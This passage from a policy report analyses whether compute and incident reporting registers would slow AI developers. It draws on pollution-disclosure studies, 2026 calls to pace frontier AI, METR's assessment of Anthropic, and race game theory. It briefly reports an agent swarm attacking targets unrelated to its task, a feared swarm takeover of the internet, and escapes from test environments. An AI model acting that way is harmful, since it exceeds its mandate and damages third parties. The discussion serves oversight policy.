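Causes other than reporting also contributed to the decline. EPA's *Trends in Releases* lists changes in production, raw materials and pollution controls among the reasons releases change, and attributes most of the 21% fall between 2013 and 2022 to metal mines disposing of less waste on land. A study of petroleum refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concludes that people have overstated the register's effect and underestimated the benefits of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a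 legal limit on one pollutant may release less of the others too.

Part of the fall may also come from factories that no longer have to report. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and releases 2,000, then processes 24,000 the next year and releases 1,900. It is now below the reporting threshold, so its reported releases drop from 2,000 pounds to zero, although it released only 100 pounds less. *What do we really know* (Bennear 2008) estimates from Massachusetts data that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the state's reported decline, and could put factories in the wrong quarter of a performance ranking up to 45% of the time.

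Some of those factories may have trimmed their chemical use to avoid the paperwork, while others may have had a slow year. The public data look the same either way. The law also lets factories report "reasonable estimates" and does not require them to measure anything new, so a factory could lower its reported figure by changing how it estimates.

### Two studies with comparison groups

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program allowed a better test. Thousands of industrial plants had to start measuring their emissions in 2010 and report them to the EPA. In most cases, the requirement applied to plants that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes a year. The EPA first published the figures in January 2012, two years after measurement began.

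Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared US plants with Canadian ones. The Canadian plants already reported under a national programme, so nothing changed for them in 2012. The sample contains 13,173 yearly observations of US plants and 1,540 of Canadian plants from 2010 to 2013. It excludes power stations and plants in California because other environmental rules could have distorted the result.

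After publication, US emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian emissions. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 14%, so the effect was probably real but may have been small. Plants do not seem to have cut emissions by producing less, because emissions per unit of output also fell, by about 7%. That estimate is less certain, since Tomar had to infer output from other pollutants. The cuts were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move production abroad, such as cement. Companies' capital spending also rose.

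In 2013, the UK began requiring listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with just over 100 listed elsewhere in the EU, using data from 2009 to 2018. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. The estimate ranges from 7.4% to 9.0%, depending on whether the analysis uses sites or companies and which other factors it adjusts for. Gross profit margins did not change significantly.

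The effect is less well established than the close match between the two studies suggests. Downar and colleagues put the UK effect at 14% to 18% in an earlier draft. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same rule, using outside estimates and figures that companies had volunteered. Downar and colleagues' published estimate of 8% rests on stronger data, because accredited outsiders had verified each site's emissions.

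That verification also makes the US result more credible, because the UK study found a similar reduction in figures that were much harder to fake. US plants certified their own reports. The EPA could fine them up to $37,500 a day for violations such as falsification, but it had taken no enforcement action by the time Tomar wrote. Tomar argues that widespread cheating is unlikely because plants would also have had to falsify their separate reports on toxic pollutants.

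A different complication in the UK study is that its companies were already under a cap. The EU's emissions trading system limits total emissions from the sites in the study and lets companies trade permits within that total. A UK company that emitted less could sell its spare permits to a company in another country, which could then emit more. Total emissions might therefore have fallen by less than 8% of the UK companies' emissions, or not at all. If some buyers were in the comparison group, the measured gap would also overstate how much the UK companies cut their emissions.

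### Comparison with peers, and other explanations

Tomar's main explanation is benchmarking, meaning that plant managers used the published data to compare themselves with competitors. The manager of a cement works may know roughly how much cement a local rival sells. Once the register shows how much fuel the rival burns, the manager can work out whether their own plant uses more fuel per tonne of cement. The US data were detailed enough for this, often covering individual boilers and furnaces.

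The best evidence comes from the timing. In 2012, plants could see each other's emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Plants that looked carbon-intensive beside their local peers in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, but their position in the unpublished 2011 figures did not predict the cuts. If the plants had been responding to something other than the published figures, such as old equipment due for replacement, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

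Other results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. The spread between high and low emitters in the same industry narrowed by 20% to 31%. Companies that frequently looked up rivals' financial filings cut their emissions by about seven percentage points more than those that did not. Plants also shifted towards the industrial processes their cleaner peers used, but Tomar had no Canadian data for comparison.

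Benchmarking might help managers find ways to cut emissions, but they also need a reason to do so, and fear of legislation seems to have been one. Emissions fell by about five percentage points more at plants whose senators had voted for climate measures. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

Reporting emissions privately to the EPA had no detectable effect. For that phase, Tomar gives a range from a 3% fall to an 11% rise, and had to estimate US emissions for the years before the programme began. A small early reduction is therefore possible, but the clear fall came only after the data were published.

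Downar and colleagues put more weight on public embarrassment, which they compare to a pillory. Each site's emissions were already in a public EU database, so anyone willing to add them up could have found a company's total. The new rule put that total in the annual report, where investors, employees and customers were more likely to notice it. The refinery study suggests another route, in which state and local governments used the toxic-release data to press companies to clean up. These explanations are compatible, and all of them depend on someone outside the reporting company and the collecting agency being able to see the figures.

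### What carries over to training runs

Some of these conditions hold for AI. Publishing greenhouse gas emissions seems to have had an effect, even though the harm is spread across the world and gives no particular neighbourhood a reason to protest. The risks from advanced AI are similarly spread out, so that alone would not make a register useless. Developers also have reason to fear stricter laws. If they behaved like the plants in Tomar's study, they might improve their published record to prevent those laws.

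A bigger problem is that many AI filings are confidential. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would have resembled the private phase of the greenhouse gas programme, in which Tomar found no reduction in emissions. The states' safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, so they are closer to the later phase. But each company writes them in its own terms, so readers cannot use them to rank developers as a plant manager could rank boilers.

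The most important difference is the companies' incentive to cut what they report. A cement maker's emissions are a by-product of burning fuel it has to buy, so some ways of cutting them save money. Training compute also costs money, but a developer buys it to get a more capable model. Reporting a large total might even help the developer by impressing customers, investors and recruits.

In Tomar's study, emissions per unit of output fell by about as much as total emissions, which suggests that plants did not use their efficiency gains to expand production. AI developers have had far larger efficiency gains, about sixfold a year by Ho and colleagues' estimate, but they have generally used the compute they saved to build better models, and the largest training runs have continued to grow. A compute register that helped developers learn from their most efficient rival could therefore speed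 up AI progress.

This has a precedent in the fracking industry, where companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Tomar cites a study by Fetter and colleagues, who found that after companies had to disclose the chemicals in their fluid, they moved their recipes closer to those of their more productive competitors. Chemicals are an input to drilling much as compute and data are inputs to training, so this study may be a better guide to detailed AI disclosures than the emissions studies are. A compute total alone would reveal much less than a recipe.

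The register's lessons about thresholds apply more directly to AI. Filing is such a small burden that few developers would shrink a valuable model to avoid it. But Bennear's findings show that data collected only above a threshold can mislead even when nobody is trying to stay below it. An official who counted only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, and might have concluded that the company had slowed down when its methods had improved.

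As a partial remedy, Congress let the EPA set a new threshold for a chemical, but the threshold must still capture "a substantial majority of total releases" of it. The EPA has set much lower thresholds for especially hazardous substances, including 100 pounds for lead and 10 pounds for mercury. A comparable rule for AI might require the threshold to cover most models near the frontier of capability, however much compute their training used. Officials would then need some information about models below the threshold, if only from public tests.

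If a compute register reduced training by 8%, researchers would struggle to detect it. Tomar used more than 14,000 observations, and the estimate still ranged from 2% to 14%. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its rule to cover no more than 15 companies, and the EU accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error. Rapid growth could also hide an 8% change, since the largest training runs have grown many times over within a few years.

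A register would be more likely to change conduct if it published something developers wanted less of, such as escapes from test environments, stolen model weights or harmful actions by their agents. Downar and colleagues point to a study of a US rule that made mining companies include accidents and safety citations in their financial reports. Mine safety improved even though those records, like the UK emissions data, were already public. An AI developer that had to publish its incidents next to its rivals' might similarly try harder to prevent them.

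A developer that must publicly report incidents might also try harder not to notice them. Mining companies already had to report accidents to a federal safety agency, but AI regulators have no comparable records to check a developer's count against. A company that looked carefully for problems could appear more dangerous than one that barely looked. A public incident register would need common definitions and some independent checking, or rankings based on it could be as unreliable as those Bennear found in Massachusetts.

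### Would seeing a rival's total lead a developer to train less?

If developers responded to one another's compute figures as plants did to emissions figures, their compute use would converge toward whichever end of the ranking they preferred. For example, if three plants emit 40,000, 200,000 and 1 million tonnes, and the two dirtier ones each close half the gap to the cleanest, their combined emissions fall from 1.24 million tonnes to 680,000. But if three developers plan runs of 4 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and the two with smaller runs each close half the gap to the largest, their combined compute rises from 1.24 × 10^27 operations to 2.12 × 10^27.

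Not all real developers could afford to do that. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 might decide it could not catch a rival at 10^27 and specialise in something cheaper. A developer that was slightly behind and had the money to catch up would probably feel the most pressure to train more.

A rival's figure can also be lower than expected, as Anthropic's was. A competitor planning an enormous run to match Anthropic might have learned from the disclosure that it needed better methods more than extra chips, and made the run smaller. But it could equally have kept the chips, improved its methods and trained an even stronger model, since better methods get more out of each operation.

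Advance notice might restrain developers more than totals published afterwards. A company rushing because it fears a rival is about to start a much larger run could wait if a reliable filing showed that the rival had no such plan. The company would have to see the filing and already prefer waiting, and models of racing developers differ on whether companies have that preference.

No study has tested the effects of disclosure on AI developers. The pollution evidence gives little reason to expect that publishing compute totals would make them train less. Publishing their methods might help them train better models, judging by the fracking case.

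## Whether reporting changes the race between developers: the 2026 calls to slow down

A filing can slow AI developers down only if some of them want to go slower but keep racing because they do not trust their rivals. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers spoke as if they were in this position.

### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that, in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire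 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He did not use "pacing" to mean that companies should stop training models.

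Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called outside evaluation the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, so his plan depends on each company finding out what the others are doing.

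His rivals quickly agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Musk also repeated an earlier idea of letting competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

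President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

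Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition was pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The leading company has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, because rivals then have less chance to overtake it. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his word is weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down when doing so would hurt its business.

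Actions are better evidence than posts on X. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September while it put new safeguards in place, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic has postponed a big run to January 2027. The companies give something up by delaying, but the delays are short, and a company might delay a run for its own reasons, such as fixing a fault.

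### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR evaluators were already working inside Anthropic when Amodei published his essay. They stayed from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to the passages thezvi quotes, they saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's AECI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

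The cause of the speedup matters most for a law based on training compute. METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, though Anthropic may well have used more compute each year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that about 80% of the speedup came from using AI in the research. Most of this was AI assisting human researchers, although the staff METR spoke to saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

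METR was skeptical of some of the more dramatic evidence. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but they answered quickly, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the contrast.

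The finding shows that Amodei was right about the acceleration, at least at his own company, but it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay appeared. METR was measuring a year of progress, and its assessment ended less than seven weeks after the essay came out. Some headlines treated the finding as proof that Anthropic had ignored its own chief executive, which the dates do not support.

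Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any conclusion depended on the missing parts.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who later disclosed the company's training compute. He said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder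 to check.

Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public and had a strong commercial reason to keep its methods secret. Concern about safety and interest in profit would both lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions how much each one mattered.

### What a compute register would have shown

METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 had been in force, Anthropic's April filing would have covered the first run and its July filing the other two, provided that the company had planned them by then and that each exceeded 10^26 operations.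 Whether the runs exceeded that threshold is not public.

Commerce would therefore have known that Anthropic was training one model after another while its chief executive called for a slower pace. That information is useful, but it would not have shown that he contradicted himself, because he had said that training would continue.

The filings would not have shown the acceleration. An official comparing yearly totals would have seen compute growing no faster than before, and might reasonably have told the Secretary of Commerce that Anthropic was keeping to its usual pace.

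Some round numbers, which are not estimates for Anthropic, illustrate how much such an official could miss. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, that is two doublings, and if its methods improve sixfold, that is about 2.6 more. If capability rises in step with the sum, the register captures 2 of 4.6 doublings, or 44% of the progress. If the overall pace then rises to 9.2 doublings a year while compute grows as before, the register still captures two, or 22%. Whatever the starting figures, additional progress from better research shrinks the share that the register captures.

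This was foreseeable by October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that large gains in mathematics and science had come mostly without larger training runs, because developers had learned to train models to reason.

A register would have been more useful for verifying OpenAI's delay. If a large run had appeared in one quarterly filing but not the next, that would have been good evidence that the company had put it on hold, and better evidence than a press report. Compute filings can confirm that a developer has postponed a large run, though not that it has slowed down.

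Officials would need different numbers to see the acceleration. According to a separate Infobae article, Anthropic has proposed measuring how much AI research its models do, how well it supervises its agents, and how it divides its computing power. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and took part in more than 90%. In one week of July, 6% of the company's research compute went to safety. If the share of research led by Claude reached 50% by the next filing, a regulator would have a warning that no count of training operations provides. But Anthropic designed these measures and collected the data, so somebody else would need to check them before a rival relied on them.

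### A two-developer game

Whether any filing could persuade a developer to slow down depends on how much that developer would gain by racing while its rival slows down. In a simple game that models this choice, two developers of similar strength each decide whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting both profit and safety.

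| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two rival developers both do best if both slow down. If only one slows down, that developer does worst, because it loses its customers and still faces the dangers of the race.

Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival slowing down. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Slowing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. A developer that puts p at 50% will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and slowing only 2. If a report raises p to 80%, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the developer will slow, even though neither developer's preferences have changed and neither faces a fine.

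The report has to be more credible than a promise, though, because a developer that intends to race gains by pretending to be cautious. It gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival also races. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be cautious or racing, and a cautious rival always files a statement that it has no large run planned. If a racing rival would falsely file the same statement half the time, reading it raises p from one-half to exactly two-thirds, which is not quite enough to change the decision. The filing changes the decision only if inspections or penalties ensure that a racing rival would file falsely less than half the time.

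If winning brings a lasting monopoly, so that the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while slowing is still worth 4p. Slowing would be better only if p were above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even a developer certain that its rival would slow down would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not help solve it.

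A penalty can change the race. If a developer that races expects to lose more than 2 through fines or lost sales, slowing is better whatever its rival does. The expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught, so if the regulator catches one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 8. Filings can help by making violations easier to find. If the regulator caught one in two, a penalty just above 4 would be enough.

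In a middle range, penalties and information work together. With an expected penalty of 1.5, slowing is better if p is above one-half, so the developer still needs some assurance about its rival, though less than in the first game. A reporting rule might therefore be more useful alongside a weak limit than alone.

The public statements of September do not show which game the leading developers are in, because a company in either game would want its rivals to slow down and would say so. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence for the first game. If recursive self-improvement works as Amodei fears, a company a few months ahead might extend its lead every month, which would raise the lone racer's payoff towards 5. The danger he describes would then make voluntary slowing harder as well as more valuable.

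### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Information can also do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which developers become more reckless as they learn more about who is ahead.

Each developer in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets a payoff between 0 and 1, or 0 in the most hostile case, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

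In a two-developer example of that hostile case, each developer is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero and each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that cut its safety to 0.8 would raise its chance of winning to about 60%, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50% to 48%.

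If each developer knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set s at half of c. The more capable developer wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety of 2/3, so the risk is 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A developer that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety no higher than 0.3, because above that level its rival could overtake it and still take some precautions. A developer that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

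Armstrong and colleagues drew the general lesson that information increases the danger, but their result assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in their later *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where a lead improves a developer's chance of winning, and does so more in a more decisive race. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Developers that discover they are close together cut their precautions, while those that discover they are far apart have less reason to. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, so more information can lower the overall risk.

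The decisiveness of a race affects whether a developer gains by cutting safety. If two evenly matched developers both have a safety level of 0.8, each has a 40% chance of winning without a disaster. In a fully decisive race, a developer that cuts its safety to 0.7 while the other stays at 0.8 is certain to win, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 70%. If the same cut raised its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to 38.5%, so it would not make the cut.

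Commercial AI looks closer to the second case. Several companies sell leading models at once, and the lead changes every few months without bankrupting the companies that fall behind. Amodei fears that self-improving AI will make the race more decisive. If it does, the older, more pessimistic result would become more relevant.

In these models, developers learn how strong a rival is, whereas in the two-developer game they learn from a report what the rival is about to do. METR's November report mostly gave the first kind of information. OpenAI learned from it that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but not whether Anthropic would slow down. If OpenAI is close behind, that news could push it to hurry. News that a rival has postponed its next large run is the second kind of information, and is more likely to slow the race. A legislature that wants to slow developers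 down should therefore care more about advance notice of plans than about scores for finished models, even though the scores are better evidence of danger.

In both race models, developers choose only once and cannot make agreements or punish one another. Real developers choose again every few months, which gives them some chance to respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves.

### Trust, and preparation for stronger rules

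One argument for starting with reports is that evidence of honesty accumulates with each filing. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its rival is dishonest, and that inspectors would expose a dishonest company's filing in one quarter out of five. A dishonest company would then have a 17% chance of getting through eight quarters without exposure. If the rival gets through all eight, the developer can raise its estimate that the rival is honest from 50% to about 86%, well above the two-thirds in the first game.

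That calculation assumes someone is checking the filings. Eight quarters of unchecked filings would not show that the company is honest. It also assumes that a company that is honest about small things will be honest about large ones, but a company planning to hide one important run could file truthfully until then.

Reports can also help a government move to a stronger law. A government that wants to limit growth in compute needs to know how fast compute is growing now, and the officials who would enforce a limit could train by reviewing filings. If Commerce already had such officials, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would be easier to shorten. California offers some support for this argument, since the state's own advisers recommended independent testing and shutdown powers less than a year after its disclosure law took effect. But the summer's break-ins did more to prompt those recommendations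 than any company's filings did.

The opposite worry is that lawmakers will pass a reporting rule and treat it as sufficient. In October 2025, safety advocates were arguing over a bargain of this sort in Washington. Dean Ball and the policy writer Anton Leicht wanted them to accept broad limits on state AI laws in return for federal regulation of the most advanced models. Shakeel Hashim rejected that deal in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* but proposed a narrower one. Congress would require transparency, and perhaps testing, and would preempt state laws only on those matters.

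If Congress had accepted even the narrower bargain, California might have been unable to act on its advisers' recommendations in November 2026. The danger of substitution therefore comes mostly from what legislators concede to get a reporting rule. The danger is much smaller when the rule leaves states free to go further, as New York and Illinois did by requiring faster incident reports than California.

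### The burden on smaller companies

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety rules to shut out competitors, and said Jack Clark was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) considered the accusation convenient for Anthropic's competitors and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said.

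People can sincerely propose rules that suit them, so the size of a rule's burden is a better guide to whether it would deter startups than the motives of those proposing it. The paperwork under the 2024 federal proposal would have taken about eight weeks of one employee's time a year, which would hardly have deterred a startup that could pay for a run of 10^26 operations.

Hosting evaluators inside the company could burden a startup far more than a large developer. If it took $2 million a year in staff time and secure equipment, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a startup training a single $10 million model would spend an extra 20% of the model's cost. Limits on growth could hurt entrants even more, since they protect the leader's advantage. Sacks's charge is weak against filings but somewhat stronger against some versions of pacing. Exempting small companies from the expensive duties would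 answer much of it, but would leave an unusually efficient small developer unexamined.

### What filings give away

McCandlish's roadmap argument is a serious objection to detailed public reports. There is a precedent in fracking, where companies copied the recipes of more productive rivals.

A compute total reveals far less, and Anthropic published rough totals of its own a month after redacting METR's report. But an efficient developer's total still hints that better methods exist and are worth looking for, which can make them much easier to find.

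Redaction also has a limit. Every developer can already learn from METR's headline that using AI heavily in research roughly doubled a competitor's pace. Redacting the details may slow developers who want to imitate this, but it doesn't hide which approach to imitate.

Governments, as well as companies, might react to filings. An official who reads that a foreign developer plans a huge run could conclude that their own country needs more caution, or that it needs more chips. The second response was one of the stated purposes of the 2024 federal proposal. Nobody has shown that a filing ever had this effect. Filings can also correct exaggerated fears. Outsiders who overestimated Anthropic's compute, for instance, were in effect assuming larger runs than the company had done.

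### Public or confidential

Companies are franker in private, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

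The public sentence was true but misleading. Investors and rivals had only the public report, which in METR's judgement understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

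Confidential filing gets better information to fewer people. A regulator with the power to act can use it well, and thezvi backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR saw. But a secret filing cannot reassure a rival, which is the purpose of reporting in the two-developer game. It fits the second game better, where the aim is to catch and punish a developer that races.

A regulator could keep the filings secret and publish only a short conclusion, for instance that no covered company had started a run above 10^27 operations that quarter. Rivals would learn what they needed for their own decisions without learning about one another's methods. The regulator would have to publish the conclusion on a fixed schedule, and even then, if it could not do so one quarter, everyone would know that a company had started such a run. That might set off the rush the scheme was supposed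 to prevent, although companies would at least be reacting to a fact instead of a rumour.

Publishing through a regulator might also ease the legal problem that Amodei raised. Companies that tell competitors their future plans risk an antitrust case, but each would be obeying the law by answering a government's questions. Altman thought the companies could start without an antitrust exemption. That seems right for hosting evaluators, which each company can do alone, but agreeing to limit how fast they all develop AI is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

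### Rivals abroad

All of this becomes harder when one of the developers in the race doesn't report. The EU and New York rules can apply to foreign developers, but DeepSeek's latest model appears to fall just below even the European threshold.

Suppose the two developers in the first game are both American and each is certain the other will slow down, so that slowing is worth 4 and racing 3. Now suppose there is also a foreign developer that neither can observe. If they slow down, it has a probability r of overtaking them, which would leave each with only 1, so slowing together is worth 4 − 3r. Assume that a developer that races stays ahead of the foreign rival and still gets 3. Slowing is then better only if r is below one-third. If both developers put the probability at 40%, they would do better to race, even with perfect domestic reporting.

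A lead makes r smaller, so American developers can slow down a little while they are well ahead, and Amodei argues that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. How long they can slow down depends on foreign developers' methods and plans, which American filings don't cover. That information would have to come from his third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, and he describes verifying such an agreement as an unsolved challenge. Until there is one, American developers must rely on intelligence reports and on the models that Chinese companies choose to publish, which show how capable a rival was some months ago.
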